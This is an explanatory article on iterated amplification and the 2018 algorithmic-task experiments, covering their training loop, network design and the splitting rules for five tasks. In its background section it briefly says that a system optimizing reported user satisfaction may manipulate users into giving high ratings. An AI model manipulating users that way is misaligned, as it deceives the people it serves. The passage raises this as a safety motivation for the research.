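# Amplification Experiments on Algorithmic Tasks

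## Background: Training Without Correct Answers

Iterated amplification is a method for training a machine-learning system to answer questions when nobody can supply the correct answers. An overseer splits a hard question into easier subquestions, the system answers those, and the overseer combines the results into an answer that the system then learns to give on its own. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the method on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of links. They did the work at the AI company OpenAI, with the long-run aim of training AI systems on jobs too large for any person to check. Most of the techniques came from earlier work on game-playing programs and reinforcement learning.

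### Where a training signal comes from

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs, using a training signal to define what counts as better. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), defines a training signal as a way to evaluate how well a system is doing in order to help it learn.

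In supervised learning, the training signal comes from ground-truth labels, which are correct answers supplied by a source outside the system for each training question. For example, a network that classifies photographs predicts a label for each one. The training procedure compares this prediction with the label a person attached and adjusts the weights to make the person's label more likely next time. Reinforcement learning replaces the correct answer with a reward, a number that scores what the system did, such as the points in a video game. The system has to find out by trial and error which actions raise the score.

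Machine-learning theory usually assumes that a training signal already exists, but in practice somebody has to produce it. Christiano and colleagues sorted tasks by who or what can do so. For some tasks a program can, such as scoring a game of Go or checking whether a list is in order. Others need a person, who can name the object in a picture or judge whether a car is driving well. A third group includes designing a city's transit system, setting economic policy and guarding a large computer network. No program computes the answer to these, and no single person can understand enough of the problem to do the task or judge someone else's attempt. People can eventually observe how well a transit system works, but each new data point takes perhaps ten years, which is of little use to a method that learns from thousands or millions of examples.

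The common workaround is to train on a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with the real goal. Christiano and colleagues give the example of user satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A system that strongly optimizes for reported satisfaction may manipulate users into giving high ratings, so the lack of a proper training signal is a safety problem as well as a practical one.

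### Amplification and distillation

Amplification means answering a question by splitting it into subquestions, having copies of a model answer them, and combining the answers. Distillation means training a model to give in one step the answer that a slower, multi-step process produced. Iterated amplification repeats these two steps, so that each improved model helps produce the next training targets.

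*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) illustrates the cycle with multiplication, an example that can be adapted to a school pupil. Suppose the pupil can add and knows the multiplication tables up to ten, but has no calculator or answer book. In amplification, the pupil works out 8 × 17 by splitting it into 8 × 10 and 8 × 7, recalling 80 and 56, and adding them to get 136. In distillation, the pupil practises until they know at sight that 8 × 17 is 136. They can then find 16 × 17 with a single addition, 136 + 136 = 272. No teacher marked any of these answers. The weakness is that errors can carry forward. If the pupil had memorised 8 × 17 as 126, they would have got 252 for 16 × 17 and gone on to practise that mistake as well.

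In the general case, Evans and colleagues arrange tasks in levels T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each slightly harder than the one before. A model learns the answers to the tasks in T₀, which correspond to the base case of a recursive algorithm. It also learns, from demonstrations, how to split a task in Tₙ into tasks in Tₙ₋₁ and combine their solutions, which corresponds to the recursive step. The model then solves tasks in Tₙ by splitting them, trains on its own solutions until it can solve them directly, and moves up a level.

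Without distillation, splitting questions would soon require too much computation. If every question splits in two, answering a question ten levels up requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 base-case answers. A model that can already answer level-nine questions directly needs only two level-nine answers. But Evans and colleagues warn that one pass through a network cannot in general reproduce an exponentially large tree of calls, and that a small network fails to learn the multiplication of large integers even from correct answers. Distillation therefore gives an approximation whose quality depends on the task and the network.

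The term "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean compressed what an ensemble (a group of networks whose predictions are averaged) had learned into a single network that took less computation to run. In iterated amplification, the teacher also takes more computation than the student, but it is built from copies of the student. Christiano and colleagues write X for the agent, the network in training, and H for the overseer. Amplify(X), the amplified system, is the overseer working with several copies of the agent. The agent learns to imitate Amplify(X), and every improvement in the agent also improves Amplify(X). The copies need not collaborate efficiently for this to work. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, the agent can still learn from them.

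### Search as the teacher

Game-playing programs had already used a cycle of this kind. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called their version expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. The "expert" is a tree search, a slow procedure that explores possible continuations of a position by simulating games. The "apprentice" is a neural network that picks a move directly from the position. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, and the expert searches each one and records how often it tried each move. A new apprentice then learns to match those frequencies. Its move preferences guide the next search, which makes the expert stronger.

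Anthony and colleagues measured both halves of the cycle. An apprentice trained on a plain search, one without hints, played about as well as that search without doing any searching itself, winning 87 of 162 games. With hints from that apprentice, the search beat the plain search in 97% of games. Consulting the network made the search about twice as slow, but the advantage was far larger than extra computing time could explain, since doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave it a win rate of only 56%.

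DeepMind's AlphaZero used the same idea on a much larger scale. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained a network that takes a board position and gives a probability for each move, **p**, and an estimate of the final result, v. A tree search guided by **p** and v arrives at its own move probabilities, **π**, which are usually better than **p**. The program plays both sides of a game by **π**, and at the end the rules determine the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the quantity

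l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² pulls the estimated result v towards the actual result z. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards those of the search, which is distillation. The last term only keeps the weights small. AlphaZero started from random play. After training, it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, while examining about 80,000 positions a second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

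*Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes both programs as approximate policy iteration, in which a planner finds improvements on the current way of playing and a network learns to imitate them. For iterated amplification, the important part of AlphaZero's formula is z, the game result. Without it in both the training and the search, the network and the search could come to agree perfectly on moves that lose. The rules of the game prevent this, but they also fix the goal in advance, which limits the comparison with iterated amplification. In *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, AlexMennen (2018) pointed out that people often measure a Go program's success on a single scale, without separating how capable the system is from whether it pursues the right goal.

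### Estimates that learn from estimates

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, is more distantly related. Christopher Watkins introduced it in his 1989 doctoral thesis, and recalls in *Turing Award 2025*, a short memoir, that the idea came from a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by solving smaller ones and reusing their answers. The textbook's methods assumed complete knowledge of the problem, and Watkins asked whether an agent could apply dynamic programming step by step while exploring a world it did not know.

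The method learns a function Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. When the agent takes the action, receives a reward r and lands in a new situation s′, the training target for Q(s, a) is

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Imagine a corridor with a reward of 1 for stepping out at the far end, and let γ be 0.9. Once the agent has learned that the step out of the last cell is worth 1, the target for the cell before it is 0.9, and for the one before that 0.81. Nobody labelled those cells. The values spread backwards from the exit, each estimate learning from a neighbouring one. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* uses the term bootstrapping for such updates, which rest on other learned estimates and do not wait for the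 final outcome.

Bootstrapping can go wrong when a neural network supplies the estimates. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) note that the targets depend on the network's own weights, whereas supervised learning fixes its targets before training begins. Earlier researchers had shown that such networks could diverge instead of settling on stable estimates. Mnih and colleagues kept training steady partly by replaying randomly chosen past experiences, and their network beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari games. But each target still included the reward r, which was real information from the game. In 2018 it was much less clear whether a network could learn from its own changing answers without any reward, and Christiano and colleagues set out to test this, among other things.

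### Learning the steps of a program

Another line of research taught networks to carry out algorithms by showing them the intermediate steps. Reed and de Freitas (2015), in *Neural Programmer-Interpreters*, trained a network on execution traces, which are complete records of the steps a program takes on a given input. For 96 + 125, the steps are to add the right-hand column, write 1, carry 1, move every pointer one place left, and repeat until the digits of 221 are in place. At each step the network chooses which subprogram to call next, what arguments to pass to it, and whether to stop. A stack stores the state of the calling program until the subprogram finishes. A trace contains far more information than a label, so the network needs fewer examples, but generating the traces requires a program that already solves the whole problem.

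In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) changed the traces so that programs called themselves. Each call starts with a blank internal state, so the network only handles a small local piece of the problem, however long the input. For bubble sort, which orders a list by swapping neighbours, they trained the network on lists of at most two numbers. Without recursion, it sorted 6.7% of three-number lists and no eight-number lists. With full recursion, it sorted every test list, up to 90 numbers long. Recursion also allowed Cai and colleagues to prove that the learned program was correct for inputs of any length, because they only had to check a finite set of base cases and reduction rules.

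Researchers have since trained language models on traces too. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model, whose training data included execution traces from more than 120 million Python functions.

The 2018 agent lacks the recursive structure that made the proof possible. Splitting only produces training targets, one layer at a time, and the trained agent answers in a single step. Christiano and colleagues saw this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole, and the agent can find shortcuts that look nothing like the overseer's method. However, knowing that the splitting rule is correct provides little evidence that the agent will answer new questions correctly.

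### No external objective

Christiano and colleagues removed the external objective that these methods rely on. Expert iteration learns from the results of games, Q-learning from rewards, and the trace-trained networks from correct traces. In iterated amplification, the task is defined only by how the overseer splits questions and combines answers. For example, an overseer comparing two designs for a transit system might ask how useful each would be, what each would cost and what could go wrong, and then weigh the answers. An overseer who cared twice as much about cost would be setting a different task, and the agent would learn that one instead. Because combining the answers involves value judgements, the proposal makes a person the overseer, in the hope that the agent will learn those judgements as it becomes competent. According to OpenAI, expert iteration reinforces an existing training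 signal, while iterated amplification builds one from scratch.

Training "from scratch" still depends on outside facts. The overseer can ask primitive questions, each about a single fact of the case, and always receives the correct answer. The overseer must also correctly understand how the pieces fit together. If the rule for splitting questions were wrong, the agent would learn the wrong task, and no score or answer key would reveal the error.

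The method is hard to test on a task whose answers nobody knows, because nobody can tell whether training worked. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose problems that ordinary algorithms can solve, and kept the solutions out of the amplification training. OpenAI described these as solutions "which we pretend we don't know". The researchers used the correct answers to measure the agent's accuracy and to train a second network for comparison. The problems can be solved through small one-step deductions, but piecing all the deductions together by hand would take exponential effort. This imitates the position of a person who knows how the parts of a job fit together but cannot do the whole job.

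A short program also replaced the human overseer, because working with real people would have added complications and OpenAI judged tasks beyond human scale too hard for a prototype. Christiano and colleagues accepted that such experiments could not show whether people can break down real-world problems. They wanted to learn whether an agent trained without correct answers could keep pace with one trained with them.

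## The 2018 Training Method, Step by Step

The 2018 experiments trained two networks side by side. The agent X learned to answer questions, and the overseer model H′ learned to imitate the overseer H so that training could continue without consulting H about every question. Christiano and colleagues combined H and X into an amplified system in which H asks X one subquestion at a time and then decides on a final answer. X learns from those final answers by ordinary supervised learning. They did not try having the amplified system define a reward for X to maximize instead, though they suspected that many important applications would need this.

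### Four processes at once

Training consists of four processes that run in parallel from beginning to end:

1. H answers randomly drawn questions with help from X. For a question Q, H chooses a first subquestion Q₁, and X gives the answer A₁. H then chooses Q₂, and so on up to a fixed number k of subquestions, before giving a final answer A. The program stores every step.
2. H′ trains on these records. It learns to predict each decision H made, meaning every subquestion and the final answer.
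3. H′ takes the place of H and answers newly drawn questions with help from X. The program keeps only the question and the final answer, the pair (Q, A).
4. X trains on these pairs, adjusting its weights to make the answer A more likely when it receives the question Q.

The record from the first process is a transcript:

τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, Q₂, A₂, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

A small case of one of the five tasks shows what goes into it. A permutation σ rearranges a set of numbers. Suppose σ sends 1 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 6, 6 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 7, and 7 back to 1. The question is where 3 ends up after five applications of σ, written σ⁵(3). The overseer's rule splits five applications into two, another two, and a last single one. If X answers correctly, the transcript is

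τ = (σ⁵(3)?, σ²(3)?, 2, σ²(2)?, 1, σ(1)?, 4, 4)

X answers the first two subquestions. The third, σ(1), is a primitive question, so the correct answer comes directly from the permutation. H returns that answer, 4, as its answer to σ⁵(3). When H′ goes through the same steps in the third process, X receives only that question and the target 4.

### Why H′ needs fresh transcripts

H′ reduces the number of decisions the overseer, H, has to make. If H were a person, making several decisions for every training question would take far too much time. Christiano and colleagues expected H′ to need much less data than X, because choosing subquestions and combining answers is simpler than solving the whole task.

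But H′ cannot learn this job once and then stop, because H's decisions depend on X's answers, which change as X improves. At the start, X answers at random. It might give 6 as the answer to σ²(3), in which case H would ask for σ²(6) next. If X happened to answer correctly with 5, H would look up σ(5) and return 2, which is wrong even though H followed its rule perfectly. With permutations this hardly matters to H′, because H passes on whatever number it receives. In other tasks, H must check the answers and return a special "?" symbol when they are inconsistent or inconclusive. An H′ trained only on early transcripts would have seen many nonsensical answers and very few sensible ones to combine. The first two processes therefore keep running throughout training.

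Researchers had already studied a similar problem in imitation learning, where a network learns to copy an expert's decisions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, considered imitators whose decisions affect the situations they face next, such as a program steering a car in a racing game. If the imitator errs with probability ε in the situations an expert would reach, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over T decisions, because one mistake can lead to situations that its training never covered. Their remedy, DAgger, is to run the imitator, ask the expert for the right decision in each situation it reached, and retrain on all the data gathered so far.

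Like DAgger, the 2018 loop collects new expert decisions as it goes, but H chooses the subquestions in the transcripts, whereas DAgger would eventually let H′ choose them. H′ therefore learns to handle X's current answers but gets no practice with the consequences of its own mistakes. This was probably harmless here, since answering a question took only three to ten calls to H′. With ten decisions (T) and an error rate (ε) of one in a thousand, the worst case, T²ε, is 0.1 mistakes per question. A person breaking up a research problem might make hundreds of decisions, and the worst case would be much larger because it grows with the square of that number.

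### How competence spreads

An untrained X can't give useful answers, but H can answer some questions without it. H can find σ²(3) with two primitive questions, since σ(3) is 5 and σ(5) is 2. Third powers take one more primitive question. Once H′ has learned the rule, it answers these questions correctly however bad X is, and X learns to reproduce its answers.

This makes fourth to seventh powers possible, because the rule reduces each of them to second or third powers and at most one extra lookup. Once X learns these, powers 8 to 15 become possible, then 16 to 31, and finally 32 to 63, so five layers cover every power in the task.

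The loop samples deep and shallow questions together, although OpenAI described this progress as a series of stages. A curriculum controlled the size of the permutations and graphs, but none of the four processes requires X to finish one recursion depth before starting the next. The targets for deep questions are mostly wrong early on, but X still trains on them. These targets improve as the answers to their subquestions improve. The program also discards each question-answer pair after using it about ten times, so X does not keep training on old, bad answers.

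Each step loses some accuracy. X imitates the amplified system, so it is slightly less accurate than that system on questions of the same depth. The amplified system is slightly less accurate on questions one layer deeper than X is at the current layer, because it needs several correct answers from X. If X is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, two subanswers are both right about 98% of the time. X can therefore become reliable on deeper questions only after it is very reliable on shallower ones.

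### One split per target

To produce a target for σ⁶³(x), H′ asks X two questions about σ³¹ and then makes one lookup. H′ doesn't split the σ³¹ questions because X has already learned to answer them. Splitting all the way down would take only 63 lookups here, but the number grows exponentially with depth, which would make this infeasible for much deeper questions. The results of the full tree of subquestions build up in X's weights during training, without the whole tree ever existing at one time.

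The drawback is that an error in X's answers about σ³¹ usually passes into the target for σ⁶³, and the correction has to spread upward from the primitive questions through new targets at every layer in between.

The trained agent X need not use the overseer's method, because it trains only on the question Q and answer A, whereas H′ trains on whole transcripts. Training does not reward X for producing the intermediate values 2 and 1 before it answers that σ⁵(3) is 4. X also has access to the whole permutation, while H looks up only a few facts. X could compute σ² for every element in one layer of the network and use the results to compute σ⁴ in the next, so that it has many answers before it receives a question. Christiano and colleagues wrote that, if all goes well, the agent approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H, though it will generally not work the way the team would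 have.

### The networks

X is a Transformer, the type of network that underlies modern language models. Its main operation is attention, which updates the representation of each item with a weighted mix of information from other items. Christiano and colleagues adapted the design to the form of the questions but otherwise kept it standard where they could, because they wanted to study the training process and not new architectures.

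Each question is about a context, such as a permutation or a graph, which the network receives as an unordered set of facts. For a graph, each fact is an edge. Pairs of the eight symbols a to h can name 64 vertices, so "abcd" can stand for an edge from vertex ab to vertex cd. A context contains 8 to 128 facts, each two to eight symbols long.

The network first turns each symbol into a list of 100 numbers. It joins the lists for each fact in order, because an edge from ab to cd differs from an edge from cd to ab, and converts the result into a single vector of 512 numbers. The order of the facts does not matter, so the network receives no information about their positions in the list, whereas a language model needs the position of each word in a sentence.

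Six layers then process the facts together. If x stands for the vectors entering a layer, the layer computes

y = LayerNorm(x + Attention(x))

z = LayerNorm(y + BatchNorm(MLP(y)))

and passes z on to the next. The attention step, which has eight parallel parts called heads, combines information from different facts. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small two-layer network with 2,048 hidden units that processes each fact separately. LayerNorm and BatchNorm rescale the numbers to keep training well behaved.

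Questions enter in the same format and pass through three further layers, which attend to the processed facts. Christiano and colleagues removed the attention between questions that a standard Transformer decoder would include, because the questions in a batch are unrelated and the answer to one should not depend on the others. The three layers produce one 512-number vector per question, and a small network turns it into an answer one symbol at a time. For each symbol, the network can choose from the vocabulary or copy from the input by selecting a fact and then a position within it. Copying suits these tasks because the answer is often the name of something in the context.

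H′ is also a Transformer decoder that can copy symbols, but it works on the sequence of questions and answers so far and never sees the whole context. In the permutation example, it must copy the 2 from X's first answer into the next question, σ²(2), which it can do without knowing where σ sends 2. The same restriction is meant to let a human overseer direct work on material too large to read. For example, someone could ask for the largest risks in a hundred-page design document and split that question sensibly after looking at only a few parts of it.

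A training run lasted between 100,000 and 200,000 batches. Each batch contained 50 contexts, and each context had as many questions as facts. By the end of training, that number was 64 or 128, so a batch held 3,200 or 6,400 questions. The optimizer was Adam, a standard method for adjusting weights, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a β₂ setting of 0.98 and a limit on the size of each update.

Christiano and colleagues chose these settings based on early supervised experiments, and they added BatchNorm because it had clearly helped in such experiments. Ground-truth labels therefore somewhat influenced the design, although the amplification training itself used none. Anyone using the method on a problem with no known answers would have to tune the network another way.

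### One encoding for many questions

Most of the work of answering a question about a large context goes into understanding the context. Christiano and colleagues therefore divided X into the two parts just described. The six-layer part encodes the context once, and the three-layer part uses that encoding to answer a batch of questions. During training, the program draws a context together with many questions about it, whereas a simpler design would draw one question at a time.

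The saving is even more useful when H′ and X are used together, because all the subquestions that come from σ⁵(3) concern the same permutation, and X can answer them without encoding it again. Sharing the encoding made training about ten times faster overall.

### Averaging the agent's weights

X learns from targets that it helped to produce, so every update to its weights also changes the targets. To steady this process, Christiano and colleagues generated answers with H′ using a running average of X's weights over about 1,000 batches instead of its latest weights. This technique is known as Polyak averaging.

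They compared it to the target network in Q-learning, where the training targets also come from the network's own estimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a target network as a delayed copy of the network in training. The copy, with weights θ⁻, supplies the targets, and the program periodically overwrites θ⁻ with the current weights θ. The targets stay fixed between updates because changing them at every step could make learning unstable, but they must change eventually for learning to progress.

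*Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking* (2025) contrasts this sudden replacement with a gradual version, which moves the copy a small distance at every step:

θ⁻ ← θ⁻ + α(θ − θ⁻)

Averaging over 1,000 batches corresponds to an α of roughly 1/1,000. Since a run lasted at least 100,000 batches, the copy lagged behind X by no more than about 1% of training. Christiano and colleagues reported that averaging seemed to improve stability in early experiments and did not slow learning much. They gave no measurements, so it is unclear how much the method depends on averaging.

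The same device has reappeared in work that trains language models on their own outputs. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a model to match the answers it gives when it can also see an expert's worked example. The version that sees the example acts as the teacher, and by default its weights are a moving average of the student's. This resembles amplification in that extra help makes a model a better teacher for itself, but the help is an expert demonstration for each question, which iterated amplification has to do without.

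Averaging does not always make such a loop safe. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports an experiment on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in which the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each update. The student learned to give shorter and more confident answers, the updated teacher then gave still more confident ones, and performance fell further than with a fixed teacher. A rate of 5% averages over only about 20 updates, far fewer than in 2018. A longer average would only have slowed this feedback, because averaging smooths out random fluctuations in the targets but cannot remove an error that is always in the same direction.

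Freezing the teacher was an option in that experiment, but it would defeat the purpose of iterated amplification, because a frozen X could only support targets one layer deeper than the questions it could already answer. So the protection against steady drift has to come from the primitive questions, whose answers are always correct, and from H, whose rule never changes.

### What "learned decomposition" means

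Christiano and colleagues concluded that their method works when the objective is "implicit in a learned decomposition". For each task, the researchers wrote a program, H, that chooses the subquestions and combines the answers. The decomposition was learned only in the sense that H′ learned to predict H's decisions from examples of them.

H′ was trained only to match H, so nothing in its training favoured subquestions that lead to better answers. If H had split questions wastefully, H′ would have learned to do the same, and a more efficient split would have counted as an error. The scope was also narrow. Evans and colleagues point out that the 2018 work trained a new model for each task, and that each rule breaks a problem into smaller problems of the same kind. H′ therefore never had to decide what kind of problem it was facing.

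The experiments could have worked without H′. H is a short program that takes almost no compute to run, so it could have produced every training target itself. To imitate a human overseer, whose time is scarce, Christiano and colleagues limited how often they called H. The experiments therefore show that a network can learn a tidy, consistent rule from a limited number of examples and then replace the program that produced them. Christiano and colleagues said that this gave no evidence about whether a network could learn the messier ways in which people divide real problems.

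Christiano and colleagues imagined eventually handing more of the work to X, including the choice of subquestions. But discovering good decompositions from scratch is harder to fit into the method, because a search needs some way to tell better candidates from worse ones. They wrote that with an outside measure of quality, a person wouldn't need to propose a decomposition, since an AI could search for whatever predictor worked best. Without such a measure, a network free to change how questions are split and answers combined could also change what counts as a correct answer.

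## The Five Tasks and How Each Was Split

Christiano and colleagues defined each of the five tasks by a context, the questions the agent X had to answer about it, the primitive questions the overseer program H could look up, and a task-specific rule that H followed to split questions. The number N, which sets the size of the context, grew from 8 to 64 during training.

| Task | Context | Questions for X | Primitive questions | Splitting rule |
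|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A permutation σ of N elements | What is σᵏ(x), for k from 2 to 63? | What is σ(x)? | Halve k, rounding down, and apply that power twice; if k is odd, apply σ once more |
| Sequential assignments | A function f of two numbers from 1 to 8, and N definitions such as x := 7 or x := f(y, z) | What is the value of x? | What is the definition of x? What is f(a, b)? | Look up x; if it is f(y, z), ask for y and z, then look up f for those values |
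| Wildcard search | A function f that gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits, with N non-zero values | What is the sum of f over all strings matching a pattern such as 0∗∗1∗∗? | What is f(x)? | Replace the first ∗ with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums |
| Union find | N vertices forming √N separate trees, with one labelled vertex in each | What is the label in x's tree? What is a vertex on the path from x to the labelled vertex? How far away is the labelled vertex? | What is a random neighbour of x? Are x and y connected? Does x have a label, and which? | Ask for a vertex y on the path to the labelled vertex, then ask for the label in y's tree |
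| Shortest path | N vertices and 2N one-way edges | What is the distance from x to y? What is the first vertex on the path from x to y? | What is a random neighbour of x? Is there an edge from x to y? | Ask for the first vertex z on the path, then ask for the distance from z to y and add 1 |

The last two rules are simplified here. The full rule for shortest path works quite differently from the first three, as explained below.

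### Halving a power

The rule for powers is the one that split σ⁵(3) in the earlier transcript. For a smaller permutation that sends 1 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 1, it gives

σ⁵(1) = σ(σ²(σ²(1))) = σ(σ²(4)) = σ(3) = 4

This is correct, because three applications bring 1 back to where it started, so five have the same effect as two.

Writing k in binary shows why powers from 32 to 63 need five levels of splitting. Starting from σ⁴⁵, the powers at successive levels are 22, 11, 5, 2 and 1. In binary, halving a number and rounding down simply deletes its last digit, so the same sequence is

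101101 → 10110 → 1011 → 101 → 10 → 1

Every number from 32 to 63 has six binary digits, so five splits reduce it to one digit, which stands for σ¹, a primitive question.

Christiano and colleagues also wrote the powers in the questions in binary. This made the task easier for H′, the network that imitates H. To get from 45 to 22, H′ only had to copy every digit except the last, and the last digit determined whether it needed an extra lookup. With decimal numbers, H′ would have had to learn to divide by two.

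### Patterns and definitions

In wildcard search, each ∗ can stand for 0 or 1, so the pattern 01∗∗10 matches four strings. To find the sum over those strings, H asks X for the sums over 010∗10 and 011∗10 and adds them. If the answers are 2 and −1, H returns 1. Each split removes one wildcard, and a pattern with no wildcards is a primitive question, so the hardest pattern, ∗∗∗∗∗∗, takes six successive splits.

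Here H′ has to learn more than copying. Each integer has its own symbol, and nothing about the symbols for 2 and −1 indicates that they add up to 1, so H′ has to learn such sums from examples. Having a symbol for each integer also makes the vocabulary large, but most symbols occur so rarely that the network can ignore them.

Sequential assignments resemble a small computer program or a spreadsheet. Some variables have fixed values, and others depend on variables defined earlier. To find x = f(y, z), H asks X for the values of y and z. If these are 3 and 5, H looks up f(3, 5) in the context and returns the result. At full size, the first eight variables have fixed values, and each of the other 56 applies f to a random pair of earlier variables.

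### The cost of unrolling the rules

Using the rules directly, without a trained agent, would be inefficient for all five tasks, according to Christiano and colleagues. Sequential assignments show the problem most clearly. Consider four definitions:

a := 3

b := f(a, a)

c := f(b, b)

d := f(c, c)

To find d, the rule evaluates c twice, once for each place where it appears. Each evaluation of c requires two of b, and each of those requires two of a. That makes 15 evaluations for four variables, and each additional line of this kind roughly doubles that number, so 30 lines would require more than a billion evaluations. An ordinary program would go through the definitions in order and store each value, which takes 30 steps.

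The repetition comes from treating every subquestion as new. With a trained agent, computing a target for d takes only two calls to X, however long the list is. X may also learn to compute each value once and reuse it.

Random problems need far fewer lookups than this example. If each new variable uses two random earlier ones, it needs on average twice as many lookups of fixed values as a typical earlier variable. With eight fixed values to start, the nth variable needs an average of 2n/9 lookups, or about 14 for the 64th. The pattern ∗∗∗∗∗∗ takes 64 lookups, about as many as σ⁶³. The growth would become an obstacle only in much larger problems, such as patterns with 30 wildcards. For these three tasks, a patient overseer could therefore have answered most of the questions without help from X.

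### Shortest path: improving a guess

The shortest-path rule cannot be unrolled at all, because one of its questions leads straight back to itself. It has two parts. To find the distance from x to y, H takes these steps:

1. Check whether there is an edge from x to y. If so, return 1.
2. Ask X for the first vertex on the path from x to y, and call the answer z.
3. Check whether there is an edge from x to z. If not, return "?".
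4. Ask X for the distance from z to y, and return that distance plus 1.

This part shrinks the problem, since z should be one step closer to y than x is. But it relies on a good answer in step 2, and H has no direct way to find the first vertex on a path. The second part of the rule therefore works by trial and comparison:

1. Ask X for the first vertex on the path from x to y, which is the very question H is trying to answer. Call the answer z.
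2. Get an alternative, w. Half the time, ask X the same question again. Otherwise, look up a random neighbour of x.
3. Check whether x has edges to z and to w. If it has neither, return a random neighbour of x. If it has only one, return that vertex.
4. If it has both, ask X how far each one is from y, and return the closer one.

For example, suppose a graph has the edges s → p, s → r, p → q, q → t and r → t. The route from s to t through r has two steps, and the route through p and q has three, so the correct first vertex is r.

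X first learns that the distances from q to t and from r to t are 1, because H can look up those edges. X next learns the distance from p to t. The only neighbour of p is q, so H soon returns q as the first vertex, and the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. Suppose H asks for the first vertex from s to t, and X wrongly answers p. If the alternative is r, H asks for the distances from p and r to t, gets 2 and 1, and returns r. Once X has learned this better answer through training, H can find the distance from s to t by adding 1 to the distance from r to t.

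The improvement can be quite fast. Suppose X answers p half the time and r half the time, and its distances are already correct. H returns p only if the guess and the alternative are both p, which happens a quarter of the time, so 75% of the new training targets are r. If X learns to give r that often, about 91% of the targets in the next round are correct, and about 97% in the round after that.

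The random neighbour matters when X is consistently wrong. If X always answered p, asking it again would not help, but the random neighbour would still make r the target a quarter of the time. Without it, X and H could go on agreeing on the longer path.

Evans and colleagues compare this rule with the textbook recursion for shortest paths. To find the distance from s to t, the textbook rule takes every vertex with an edge to t, adds the length of that edge to the vertex's own distance from s, and keeps the smallest total. H cannot list all the neighbours of a vertex and can only draw one at random or check a particular edge, so it compares two candidates at a time and relies on X to retain the better one. As a result, recursion depth fits this task poorly. The distance question has a natural depth, the number of steps to the target, but the first-vertex question has none and depends on repeated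 training, much as a value estimate in Q-learning improves over many updates.

The last step of the printed rule looks like it contains a mistake. The paper has H ask how far each candidate is "from z", but z is itself one of the candidates, and comparing distances from z would ignore the target y. In the example above, z is p, and no path leads from p to r or back to p, so the comparison would have no answer. The rule makes sense if "z" is a misprint for "y", so the description above uses y.

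Even with this correction, the rule can pick the wrong first vertex. Christiano and colleagues define the distance from a vertex to itself as the length of the shortest loop through it, rather than 0. Suppose x has an edge straight to y, so that the correct first vertex is y itself. If the other candidate, w, also has an edge to y, its distance to y is 1. The distance from y to itself is usually greater, so H would return w. This doesn't affect answers to the distance question, because H checks for a direct edge before it asks for a first vertex. But X would learn the wrong answer to some first-vertex questions, and nothing in the training would correct it.

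Union find uses similar ideas. Each tree contains one vertex with a label from 1 to 8, and the task is to find the label in the tree that contains x. The simplified rule is to find a vertex y on the path from x to the labelled vertex, then ask for the label in y's tree. Since x and y are in the same tree, this question has the same answer as the original, and H makes progress only if y is closer to the label. X also has to learn how far each vertex is from a label, presumably so that H can compare candidates. The vertex y can be anywhere on the path, so a good answer may skip several steps.

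### When the answers do not fit together

H can also answer "?" when it detects an error in X's answer. In the small graph, X might name q as the first vertex on the path from s to t. H finds no edge from s to q, so it returns "?" as the distance. Without this option, H would have to add 1 to a distance measured from the wrong vertex, and X would train on the result.

The check catches only some errors. If X correctly names r but wrongly gives its distance to t as 4, H still returns 5, because the rule does not test the distance. Returning "?" therefore keeps obvious nonsense out of the training targets but does not guarantee that the remaining targets are correct.

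Early in training, "?" is very common in the shortest-path task. The smallest graphs have 8 vertices and 16 edges, so each vertex has two outgoing edges on average, and a randomly named vertex is a neighbour of x about a quarter of the time. Even if X always named a real vertex, about three-quarters of the distance questions without a direct edge would get the answer "?".

X could have become stuck answering "?", because H would then receive "?" in reply to its subquestions and have nothing better to return. The rule for first vertices prevents this because it never returns "?". If both candidates are wrong, H returns a random neighbour of x, which at least passes the edge check. X therefore soon learns to name real neighbours, and numerical distances replace the "?" answers, starting with the vertices closest to the target. If no path to the target exists, "?" remains the correct answer.

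### The curriculum

Training began with contexts of size 8. Whenever X's accuracy reached 85%, the program increased the maximum size, up to 64. Half of the contexts had the current maximum size, and the other half had sizes drawn from a power-law distribution between 8 and the maximum, so X kept training on smaller problems.

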